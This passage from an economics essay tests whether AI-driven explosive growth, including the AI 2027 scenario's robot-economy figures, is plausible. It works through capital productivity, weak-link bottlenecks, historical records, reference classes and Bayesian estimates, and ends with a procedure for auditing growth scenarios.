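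g = sA − d

Because A stays the same as capital builds up, growth doesn't slow down. With continuous compounding, doubling in a year requires g = ln 2, or 0.69. If the economy reinvests half of its output and a tenth of its capital wears out each year, then

A = (0.69 + 0.1) / 0.5 ≈ 1.6

Today A, the annual output per dollar of capital, is roughly 0.3. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes capital worth 2.5 years of output, which makes A 0.4. With the same investment and depreciation, those values give growth of 5 to 10 percent a year. Full automation would therefore double output in a year only if each dollar of capital also yielded four or five times as much output. Reinvesting more would lower the A required. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* put most of their new capacity into building more, and if they reinvested 80 percent of their output, A would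 need to be only about 1.0.

Cheap machine workers could raise A, because they would add a lot of output for little capital. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth passes 30 percent a year when a machine that does one person's job costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000. If we ignore depreciation, as they do, that condition implies that A is about 0.3 × (150,000/cost)^0.7. The table applies this formula to several costs, again assuming that half of output is reinvested and a tenth of capital wears out.

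| What replaces one worker | Cost | A | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only, best guess | $15,000 | 1.5 | 1.1 years |
| Computing and a $100,000 robot, running day and night | $27,000 | 1.0 | 1.8 years |
| Computing and a $100,000 robot, one per job | $115,000 | 0.36 | 8.6 years |
| Computing only, high estimate | $150,000 | 0.3 | 14 years |

The best guess comes from 2023 hardware prices and an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. The high estimate assumes the brain does ten times as much. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost of robots, but mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. A machine running day and night works about four times as many hours as a person, which explains the second row.

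So the one-year doubling in *AI 2027* is possible in this model only if a machine worker, including its body, costs about $14,000. The price of computing was halving about every two and a half years when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, and mass production could make robots much cheaper. But chips wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings. If a quarter of the capital wore out each year, the doubling time in the first row would rise to 1.4 years.

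The number of machine workers would also start small. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain, which nobody had. If computing power grew by a factor of 2.25 a year, as Dean projects through 2027, that limit would rise to more than a billion in three years.

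### The argument in *AI 2027*

The appendix on robot economies in *AI 2027* starts from the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. In the story, superintelligent AI manages a similar conversion about five times faster. Existing factories make robots, the robots help to build better factories, and those factories make better robots. *AI 2027* calls this speed a reasonable guess at what a million superintelligences could achieve, but a very uncertain one.

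To estimate how fast the robot economy could grow after that, they look at how long a car factory takes to produce its own weight in cars. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. They estimate the factory's weight by comparing it with the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the factory's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons, so it would produce its own weight in cars in under five months.

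A factory that can make its own weight in cars is still far from able to build another factory. The cars contain steel, batteries and chips from other plants, which depend on mines and power stations. If these plants, mines and power stations together weighed ten times as much as the car factory, the whole chain would take about four years to produce its own weight in cars. To reproduce itself, the chain would have to make furnaces and chip-making equipment instead, some of which is much harder to build than cars.

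The appendix then cites plants and insects, some of which double in number within weeks, and suggests that the robot economy might eventually resemble algae that double twice a day. Davidson also uses biology to argue that complex systems can physically grow by more than 30 percent a year, which seems right. But a plant builds itself from air, water, sunlight and a few minerals, while a robot needs refined metals and chips from many specialised factories. *AI 2027* predicts that superintelligent AI will find new mines, including on the seabed, and better ways of processing ore before the robot economy outgrows existing supplies.

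The comparisons show that a one-year doubling doesn't break any physical law. They don't include an estimate of A for a complete industrial chain, which would be better evidence that the zones could grow that fast.

### Tasks that machines can't do

The worst part of a complicated process can limit the whole process, a problem economists call weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold. Weak links could limit growth from AI too, because people would still need food and houses even if software became free.

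Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Its user isn't 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. In a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which Davidson discusses, a single essential task that nobody can automate is enough to prevent explosive growth.

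How much a weak link matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is above 1, enough of one task can replace the other completely, but if it is below 1, the economy needs some of both.

Suppose half of all tasks produce an amount a, the other half produce b, and the elasticity is 0.5. Output is then

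Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

Average speed works the same way. If someone could travel half a route instantly, the journey would take half as long and the average speed would double. Here, if a and b both start at 1, output is 1. If machines then provide unlimited a for free, the first term disappears and output doubles to 2.

Making half of all tasks free therefore only doubles output. But doubling in five years means growth of 15 percent a year, above the five-year record in East Asia. Doubling in ten years means about 7 percent a year, above the ten-year peacetime record for the United States.

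This assumes that the people who used to do the automated tasks stop working. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that these workers could move to the remaining tasks. If they all did, and were as good as the people already doing them, b would double as well and output would be four times as large. That is growth of 32 percent a year over five years, or 15 percent a year over ten. Since an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician, the true figure should lie between the two cases.

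The table extends the calculation to other values. If a share f of tasks still needs people and the elasticity is σ, output grows by a factor of (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) when the displaced workers stop working and (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)) when they all move to the remaining tasks.

| Tasks made free | Elasticity | Output if workers stop | Output if workers move | Yearly growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
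| One-third | 0.3 | ×1.2 | ×1.8 | 2% to 6% |
| Half | 0.3 | ×1.3 | ×2.7 | 3% to 10% |
| Half | 0.5 | ×2 | ×4 | 7% to 15% |
| Nine-tenths | 0.3 | ×2.7 | ×27 | 10% to 39% |
| Nine-tenths | 0.5 | ×10 | ×100 | 26% to 58% |

Jones and Tonetti use the first row to argue that AI's effects could be small. Office and other mental work accounts for about a third of American GDP, and making all of it free would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Their calculation keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out any work the displaced office workers might do next.

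The right elasticity is hard to establish. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from studies of the American economy. But those studies measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, not the elasticity between tasks. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that treating AI as a perfect substitute for labour requires an elasticity far above existing estimates. That is a good reason to doubt full automation in the near future, but it doesn't rule out AI taking over particular jobs completely, because past data come from machines that mostly couldn't do a whole job.

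### How long the bottlenecks might last

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy where new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They calibrate the model in two ways.

In the slower version, machines keep improving relative to people as they have in American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been on the old trend. In the faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes in theory become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. That version starts with growth of 4.2 percent, faster than the American economy grew in the second and third quarters of 2026, so it looks too fast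 so far.

In both versions, the eventual outcome depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep caring for confused elderly patients, rewiring old buildings and teaching young children for at least several decades. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which is 0.5 percent a year in the simulations. But with an elasticity of 0.5, automating the other 95 percent would first make output 20 times as large, even if the displaced workers did no other work. If that happened over ten years, growth would average 35 percent a year before falling.

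The simulations rest on an uncertain measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks people had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The slower version also has a feedback measure of 0.95, just below the threshold of 1 at which growth would explode.

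Jones also points to 150 years of steady growth in American income per person, at about 2 percent a year. This is weaker evidence for his view than it looks. Jones and Tonetti find that if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth in American business would not have happened. New machines may have been needed just to keep growth at 2 percent, in which case a faster supply of them could raise it.

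Erdil and Besiroglu add that bottlenecks make later automation more valuable than earlier automation. If the economy automates another 5 percent of its original tasks every year, the elasticity is 0.5 and displaced workers stop working, output grows by about 5 percent in the first year and 11 percent in the eleventh. It doubles in the nineteenth, when the share of tasks left to people falls from 10 to 5 percent. Slow early growth therefore wouldn't rule out explosive growth later, but only if nearly all tasks were eventually automated.

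Bottlenecks also attract investment. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve with data. When tasks depend on each other, investment in the model goes disproportionately to tasks with little data, so automation keeps spreading. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously people take weak links, but timing matters at least as much. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with the 13 percent it quotes from Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to happen sooner. Both sides agree that growth would explode if nearly all the weak links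 were removed, so the dispute is largely about how many tasks will still need people in ten or twenty years.

### Delays, rules and physical limits

Even when a technology works, businesses can take decades to adopt it. In one of the forecasts that Cunningham collected, economists at Goldman Sachs found that productivity booms tended to start about 20 years after a breakthrough, once around half of businesses were using the technology. Another forecast gives a delay of about 30 years for electricity.

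Whether a delay prevents explosive growth depends on how large the eventual gain is. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a 10,000-fold rise in world output.

| Time to reach 10,000 times today's output | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 80 years | 12% |
| 40 years | 26% |
| 30 years | 36% |

They think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years. Even an 80-year transition would mean most of a century of growth faster than East Asia's in its best decade. But the table assumes near-total automation, so it has little bearing on a world in which AI remains useful mainly for office work.

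Delays are more damaging to scenarios with specific dates. If businesses took 20 years to adopt AI, the timeline in *AI 2027* would be wrong even if growth eventually reached 30 percent. The scenario partly avoids this problem because its robot economy builds its own new factories and doesn't need every existing business to change. Coding agents also show that customers can adopt AI within a year or two. However, a factory has to order, install and test its robots, which takes longer than the few minutes a programmer needs to start using an agent.

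Governments could slow growth further by restricting AI or requiring people to supervise it. If supervision leaves a quarter of tasks to people and the elasticity is one-third, output would rise at most eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider these values pessimistic, but concede that such a limit could plausibly block explosive growth. An eightfold rise over ten years would still average 23 percent a year.

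They consider regulation unlikely to hold growth down for decades, because the rewards for breaking ranks would be enormous. Between the 1780s and 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers got both out of the country. Davidson adds that regulation would fail to hold growth down if even one country were willing to lift its restrictions.

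Customers' preference for human workers could also limit growth. People still watch human chess players, although computers play better, and they may prefer human teachers and therapists. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this preference applies to 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks, too few to prevent a large boom in their model.

Land and energy probably wouldn't prevent 30 percent annual growth at first. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries around a thousand times as much energy as people use. They conclude that output could rise about a hundredfold even if each unit needed as much land and energy as it does now. That would take almost 18 years at 30 percent a year, and just over four at the 200 percent a year implied by the appendix of *AI 2027*. Growth that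 fast would soon require much less land and energy per unit of output.

These limits apply to the total, but local shortages could appear much sooner, for instance if mines or power stations took longer to build than robot factories. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that investment delays need not prevent explosive growth as long as the capital stock can grow by 30 percent a year, which is about twice China's fastest growth rate.

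### Whether growth has sped up before

People who argue that explosive growth is possible also appeal to history. According to Davidson, world output grew by around 0.3 percent a year in 1400 and 3 percent in 1900. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred to reach 3 percent. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30 percent. *AI 2027* cites this long acceleration to defend its own numbers.

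David Roodman, then a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. When extended, the curve reaches infinite output by 2047. A version of his model that allows for chance gives 2043 as the median first year of explosive growth, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. The economist Robin Hanson instead sees a series of separate growth modes, from foraging to farming to industry, each much faster than the last, and on that view AI could start another.

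Critics such as Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Davidson's report, question both the early data and the fitted curve. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so estimates for such early periods rely heavily on guesses about population and how close people were to subsistence. Davidson concedes that the ancient figures are highly uncertain and that most research on long-run growth emphasises one big change around the industrial revolution. A slow change of that kind could also explain why growth rose between 1500 and 1900.

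Roodman's model also fits poorly where the data are best. Growth was faster than it predicts during the industrial revolution and has been slower since 1960. Davidson attributes the recent slowdown to the change in family size, which meant that more output no longer led to more people and therefore more ideas. If that is right, AI workers could restart that feedback loop. But sharply diminishing returns to research could also have ended the acceleration, and they might still apply to AI. Davidson tested this alternative in several growth models and found it less convincing, but did not rule it out.

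Some independent evidence suggests that larger populations produced more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE. By 1500, their order from most to least technologically advanced exactly matched the order of their starting populations. If the order were random, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 120. But five regions is a tiny sample, and the more populous ones may also have had better crops and animals.

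The long-run record therefore gives some support to the idea that growth can accelerate again, but very little to any particular date. Davidson estimates a more than one-in-three chance that AI able to replace all human labour would lead to explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can automate nearly everything. Neither estimate implies a boom before 2030. In 2021, Davidson saw the absence of warning signs in economic data as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years. That is only weak evidence against the schedule in *AI 2027*, because even a sector that doubles every year shows up late in national figures.

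## Deciding how much an unprecedented rate counts against a scenario

Burnham wrote for Epoch AI about OpenAI's plan to reach $100 billion in revenue: "The outside view says: probably not. Companies usually don't do this." Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases turned out. Sceptics of explosive growth often argue the same way about whole economies. *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls growth of 30 percent a year unprecedented because it would mean massive increases in the consumption of food, energy and housing.

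Spelled out, the argument from precedent has three premises:

1. No comparable company or economy has grown as fast as the scenario requires.
2. There have been so many comparable cases that such growth would probably have happened by now if it were at all likely.
3. The company or economy in the scenario resembles those cases in whatever limits growth.

If all three are true, the scenario is very unlikely. But the answer can change completely depending on which cases someone judges to be comparable.

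### How the comparison changes the answer

Growth of 15 percent a year is either familiar or unheard of, depending on what is growing and for how long.

| What grows by 15 percent a year | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| Any country, for one year | Yes, Guyana exceeded it every year from 2020 to 2024 |
| Any country, for ten years | Yes, Equatorial Guinea and Guyana |
| An East Asian economy, for one year | Barely, South Korea in 1973 |
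| An East Asian economy, for ten years | No, the record is 11.6 percent |
| The United States, for one year | Yes, 1941 to 1943 |
| The United States since 1949, for one year | No, the record is 9 percent |
| The world, for one year | No, the record is 6 to 7 percent |

People can usually describe a scenario narrowly enough to make it unprecedented or broadly enough to find a precedent, depending on which result they prefer. The best safeguard is to take the unit, starting size and period from the scenario before looking up any records. For a US boom caused by new technology, the closest match is the US record since 1949.

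It also helps to check what growth rate a multiple implies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, describes a scenario in which AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030 and the economy grows at twice its normal rate. This is the "substantial" scenario of Korinek and colleagues. Its growth of about 5.5 percent is well below 9 percent, so it would not be a record.

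How far a scenario's growth rate exceeds the record matters as much as whether it does. Doubling times are the fairest measure of the gap, because ratios of percentages exaggerate it at high rates. An economy growing at 9 percent a year doubles in 8 years. At 15 percent it doubles in 5 years, which is 1.6 times as fast. The appendix of *AI 2027* implies 200 percent growth, which would double the economy in 0.63 years. That is 13 times as fast as at 9 percent, although the growth rate is 22 times as high.

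Companies and industries have often broken growth records by a factor of up to about two. ByteDance's revenue went from $10 billion to $100 billion in half the time Google's took, and AI revenue grew sixtyfold in a little over half the time wartime aircraft production took. A scenario that beats a record by half therefore requires something that happens among companies every decade or two. The world economy's growth rate did rise tenfold, but that took from 1400 to 1900, so a scenario that beats a record tenfold requires another industrial revolution within a few years.

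### The chance of a new record

Probability theory gives a baseline for how often to expect records. Suppose each year's growth is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. After n years, each year is equally likely to have the highest growth, so the chance that the latest year set a record is 1/n. The 2012 paper *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* points out that this holds for any continuous distribution. The paper applies the theory to weather, but the same reasoning works for any series that meets these conditions.

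The United States has 76 yearly growth rates from 1950 to 2025, so the next one would have a 1 in 77 chance of being the highest. Over the next ten years, the chance of at least one new record would be 10/86, or about 12 percent. A new peacetime record within a decade would be unusual but not astonishing, even without AI.

The rule gives the chance of growth above 9 percent, but the chance of reaching 15 percent depends on the distribution's upper tail, which the rule ignores. If growth is normally distributed with a mean of 3 percent and a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, roughly the American figures since 1949, the chance of 15 percent in a given year is about one in a million. If the chance of exceeding a rate is instead inversely proportional to the cube of that rate, it is about (1/77) × (9/15)³, or 3 in 1,000. Nobody can tell from the 76 observations which assumption is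 right, because none of them is above 9 percent.

Real growth data also violate the rule's assumptions. The highest American growth rate in the series is from 1950, its first year. If the 76 values were independent draws from one distribution, the first would have only a 1 in 76 chance of being the highest. The expected number of records, counting the first value, would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/76, or almost five, but there has been only one. This is partly because the series starts with a rebound from a recession. The rest of the gap probably reflects a downward drift in growth, since the population now grows more slowly than it did in the 1950s.

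Drift can also make records more common. *Record statistics and persistence for a random walk with a drift* (2012) mentions that researchers have used a model with a steady drift to explain temperature records under global warming. If AI gradually raised average growth, new growth records would become more common in the same way, and the count of past records would be of little use in predicting how often they would occur.

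Growth in one year also affects growth in the next. The extreme case is a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random step. *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes* (2017) finds that in a long random walk, the chance that one record immediately follows another is one-half. GDP and company revenue behave somewhat like random walks with an upward drift, so they often reach record levels. Growth rates are much closer to independent, with a correlation of about 0.3 from one year to the next for companies, so record revenue growth is less common than record revenue.

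Finally, among many countries or companies, at least one is nearly always breaking a record. If 200 countries each had 60 years of data and the rule held, about three would set a new national record every year. A scenario in which some company grows faster than any before it is therefore much more likely than one in which a company named in advance does so.

### Splitting the probability in two

The baseline assumes that the future resembles the past, but most of the scenarios are about AI making it different. To keep the two possibilities apart, let T be "AI can replace most labour by the date in the scenario" and let N be its negation, "AI can't". Let G be growth of at least 15 percent in the American economy in the year the scenario names, excluding wars and rebounds from slumps. Then

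P(G) = P(T) × P(G given T) + P(N) × P(G given N)

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of T, a 30 percent chance of such growth if T is true, and a 1 in 10,000 chance if it isn't. Then

P(G) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.03 + 0.00009 ≈ 3 percent

Nearly all of the 3 percent comes from T. The growth record covers only years when machines could not replace most labour, so it is mainly evidence about N. It is a good reason for the 0.0001, but citing it doesn't address the 0.1 or the 0.3.

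These numbers are only illustrations, so it is worth changing them.

| P(T) | P(G given T) | P(G given N) | P(G) | Share of P(G) that comes through T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 3.0% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 3.9% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.3% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.3% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 15% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 23% |

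Making growth a hundred times as likely under N raises the total by less than a percentage point, so it matters little that the historical data are compatible with any probability from one in a million to 3 in 1,000. The other two inputs matter more, because cutting either one to a tenth cuts the total to about a tenth.

Excluding wars matters because American growth exceeded 15 percent in three of the 96 years from 1930 to 2025, all during the Second World War. If G included wartime growth, nobody could justify a figure as low as 0.0001.

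Precedent is decisive when T is almost impossible by the scenario's date, as in the last row, or when the scenario rules T out. A story in which most labour becomes replaceable next month is an example of the first case. An example of the second is a story in which AI remains an office tool but the economy still grows by 15 percent. In that story, the only probability left is that of such growth without T, which the record constrains.

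The record can also matter indirectly, by changing what someone expects if T is true. In 2023, the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the explosive growth review, debated whether AI would cause explosive growth in *The Great Inflection*, published in Asterisk magazine. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20 percent a year per person, for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of it at 65 percent if AI could do most or all human tasks, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

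Besiroglu also thought AI that capable was about 80 percent likely this century. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.65 gives 52 percent, while Clancy's figures with the same 0.8 give 8 to 16 percent. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore give probabilities for the growth that differ by a factor of three to six. Even 8 percent is far higher than an estimate based on counting past years.

Researchers disagree about whether P(T) or P(G given T) causes most of the dispute. Cunningham concluded from published forecasts that people mostly differ about how capable AI will become, which concerns P(T). The economists whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed disagreed mainly about P(G given T). The survey is better evidence about economists because it asked the same people both questions, but it may not apply to wider arguments, in which many people doubt that such AI is coming at all.

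The surveyed economists also did not rule out a record. They gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance. If it happened, their combined forecasts put a 10 percent chance on growth above 8.4 percent a year in the late 2040s, faster than the American five-year record since 1949. Counting only the rapid-progress scenario, the chance of such growth is therefore about 1.4 percent. Bayesian Investor, whose author took part as a superforecaster, gave rapid progress a 49 percent chance and forecast growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050.

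### Which past cases count

Economists in the survey often started from base rates and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, have developed this comparison furthest. They call their view a "historically grounded default" for thinking about the effects of technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep progressing, but they argue that its effects will take decades to arrive even if progress is fast, because most of the limits lie outside the AI. Better models don't remove the need for people to learn new ways of working, companies to reorganise and laws to change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation at the World Bank, Narayanan contrasted a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI with an estimate that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5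 percent of work hours.

They also object to some of the records cited as evidence of fast adoption, such as a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook or Netflix. The comparison is unfair because social networks are of little use until other people join, and Netflix charged a subscription. ChatGPT's growth also slowed sharply afterwards, and it had about 200 million users a year later. Unfair comparisons can therefore make AI look unprecedented as well as make a scenario look impossible.

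Those on the other side think a new mechanism needs a new reference class. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool. Besiroglu argues more specifically that investment could produce more AI workers, something investment in electricity or computers never did.

The usual reply is that every boom has had its own new mechanism. Electric light, the combustion engine and the internet all arrived during the steady growth that Jones describes, and some inventions of that period even automated parts of research, according to Conversable Economist. Forecasts about particular jobs have also failed. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, but Narayanan's presentation cites projections that the profession will grow for decades.

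Clancy goes further and argues that replacing human labour isn't a new mechanism. Machines took over from dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand, while growth stayed near 2 percent. He explains this with an example in which inventing things gets harder, so each research task needs 1 percent more working hours every year. If machines also take over 1 percent of tasks a year, the freed workers supply just enough extra hours to keep growth steady. Automation would then raise growth only if it became much faster or eventually covered every task.

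Besiroglu replied that past machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes elsewhere, while AI could take over many tasks at once. Clancy answered that the computing power used to train AI had risen about 100-million-fold in a decade without an acceleration in economic growth. That was a fair point in 2023, but AI can't yet do most jobs, so the lack of acceleration is weak evidence about what would happen if it could.

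Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where it has happened s times in n cases. If it has never happened, the estimate is 1/(n + 2) rather than zero, so it depends heavily on how many cases are counted.

| Past cases | Event | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| 76 American years since 1949 | Growth of 15 percent | 1 in 78, or 1.3% |
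| Electricity, combustion engine, computers, internet | The technology raises long-run growth | 1 in 6, or 17% |
| The same four and the steam engine, which counts as a success | The technology raises long-run growth | 2 in 7, or 29% |
| World growth since the start of farming | Growth speeds up tenfold before a new bottleneck stops it | 60% |

The 60 percent comes from Erdil and Besiroglu, who use a version of the rule for continuous quantities. Growth has sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since the start of farming and then met one new bottleneck, slower population growth. From this, they calculate a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck within the next order of magnitude, using 1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5). They think the true chance is considerably lower, because no specific bottleneck looks strong enough.

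The percentages in the table are for different events, so they can differ without conflicting. A technology could succeed by raising long-run growth from 2 to 3 percent, far short of 15 percent. The classes of four or five inventions are so small that one doubtful entry, such as the steam engine, changes the result by 12 percentage points. Classes this small also can't justify a probability as low as 1 in 10,000. Very low figures have to come from the long list of individual years, which is informative only if AI leaves the causes of growth unchanged.

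The failed promises of earlier booms are better evidence against a scenario's dates than against its mechanism. Electric motors transformed factories, but they couldn't run a company or design a better motor, so their history is little evidence of what would happen if AI could do both. It is better evidence of how often enthusiasts overestimate what a technology can do and how soon. That is a good reason to lower P(T) for a scenario set in 2028, and a weaker reason to lower P(G given T).

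Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis could be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself, and that it would then more likely be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. This fits the split calculation, in which a forecaster who is unsure which reference class applies should expect either ordinary growth or growth far outside the record, with less probability in between.

### What broken company records say about national growth

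AI companies have grown faster than nearly all earlier companies of their size. We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much this raises the chance that records for national growth will fall next. Suppose revenue growth like that of 2026 had a 90 percent chance if T was on its way, and a 45 percent chance otherwise. Seeing that growth doubles the odds of T, from 1:9 to 2:9. P(T) rises from 10 to 18 percent, and P(G) from 3 to about 5.5 percent.

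The 45 percent is probably too low, since coding agents can sell well without being close to replacing most labour. If it were 75 percent, P(T) would rise to only about 12 percent and P(G) to 3.5 percent. So the broken records should raise the probability of explosive growth somewhat, but the size of the increase depends on how surprising the revenue would have been if AI remained a tool.

Companies also break growth records far more often than countries do. Google, ByteDance and Nvidia all grew in ways that few or no companies had before, while American growth never passed 9 percent in those years. There are thousands of companies, and each can draw on the rest of the economy to grow.

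The revenue figures are stronger evidence about forecasting from past growth. In the survey about 2025 progress that Epoch AI analysed, forecasters expected only about half of the actual AI revenue. Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure. But many forecasters expected revenue to grow two- to threefold, and tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion. People who extended the recent past, and were unusually optimistic about AI, still guessed far too low. An auditor should therefore be wary of using past growth as a ceiling for a new product, though one year's error for three related companies is a small sample.

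### A procedure for the auditor

The auditor can consider how far the required rate exceeds the closest record and whether the scenario explains why the old limit would go away.

| Required rate compared with the closest record | No new mechanism | Stated mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| At or below it | Precedent is no objection | Precedent is no objection |
| Up to twice as fast | Lower confidence | Lower confidence a little, then estimate P(T) and P(G given T) |
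| More than twice as fast | Reject | Estimate P(T) and P(G given T) separately, and reject only if their product is negligible |

"Twice as fast" means half the doubling time. The threshold is a rule of thumb based on the margin by which companies and industries usually break records. It is generous for whole economies, which break records less often.

A scenario's stated mechanism should name what limited growth in the record cases, explain how AI would remove that limit, and give enough numbers to check whether growth would then be fast enough. Mentioning powerful AI is not enough. The auditor should reject a version of a scenario if its figures contradict each other or its mechanism can't produce the required rate, whether or not that rate is unprecedented.

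The revenue path in *AI 2027* would have passed this test in April 2025. OpenBrain's run rate grows by a factor of 3.1 in 2026, compared with Gilead's record of 2.3 from a similar size. Because that means doubling only about 1.4 times as fast, and FutureSearch had named agents as the product that would generate the revenue, it was reasonable to lower confidence in the path but not to reject it. The race ending's economic growth of 35 percent in 2029 is about 3.5 times as fast as the American peacetime record. This growth has a mechanism, so its probability depends almost entirely on whether AI can replace most labour by then and how quickly factories would then be built.

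An auditor can learn more before 2029 by tracking the measures Narayanan matches to each stage of a technology's spread: benchmarks for new capabilities, experiments on users' productivity for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for the reorganisation of work. In a fast scenario, all of these should move, roughly in that order. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey supplies useful markers for the later stages, because economists forecast them both with and without assuming rapid AI progress.

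| Figure for the United States | Starting point | Economists' forecast for 2030 | Forecast for 2030 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% (2024) | 10.1% | 24.2% |
| Share of electricity used by AI | 1% (2024) | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Yearly growth in labour productivity | 1.9% (2025) | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62% (early 2026) | 61% | About 59% |

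These are markers of what economists consider rapid progress, which produces growth of only about 3.3 percent a year by 2030. A scenario with 15 or 30 percent growth should pass them years earlier.

The next date for checking revenue is August 2027. Another tripling by then would be the first of the six in You and Bye's six-year extrapolation to the size of the world economy. OpenAI and Anthropic would need to reach a combined run rate of about $315 billion by growing around 9 percent a month from the end of October 2026. Falling short would count against a continued boom in AI spending, but not much against a robot economy that starts later.

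*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), a joint statement by people from both camps, predicts that today's benchmarks will reach their limits by 2028. It also predicts that, unless AI becomes as capable as people across the board, AI will keep failing at some routine tasks and remain too unreliable for high-stakes uses through at least 2029. If companies start trusting AI with such work sooner, the auditor should raise P(T).

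GDP gives less warning, but it can rule out some paths. In the earlier example of a sector that doubles every year, total growth passes 9 percent about three years before it reaches 35 percent. On that path, the race ending would have needed growth of about 9 percent in 2026, but actual growth was near 3 percent. To produce the boom in 2029, the sector would therefore have to grow faster than doubling each year. If the robot economy made up 5 percent of output at the end of 2028 and everything else grew by 2 percent, the robot economy would have to multiply by 7.6 in 2029 to bring total growth to 35 percent. An auditor who saw a share that small could reject the scenario's date without ruling out such growth later.
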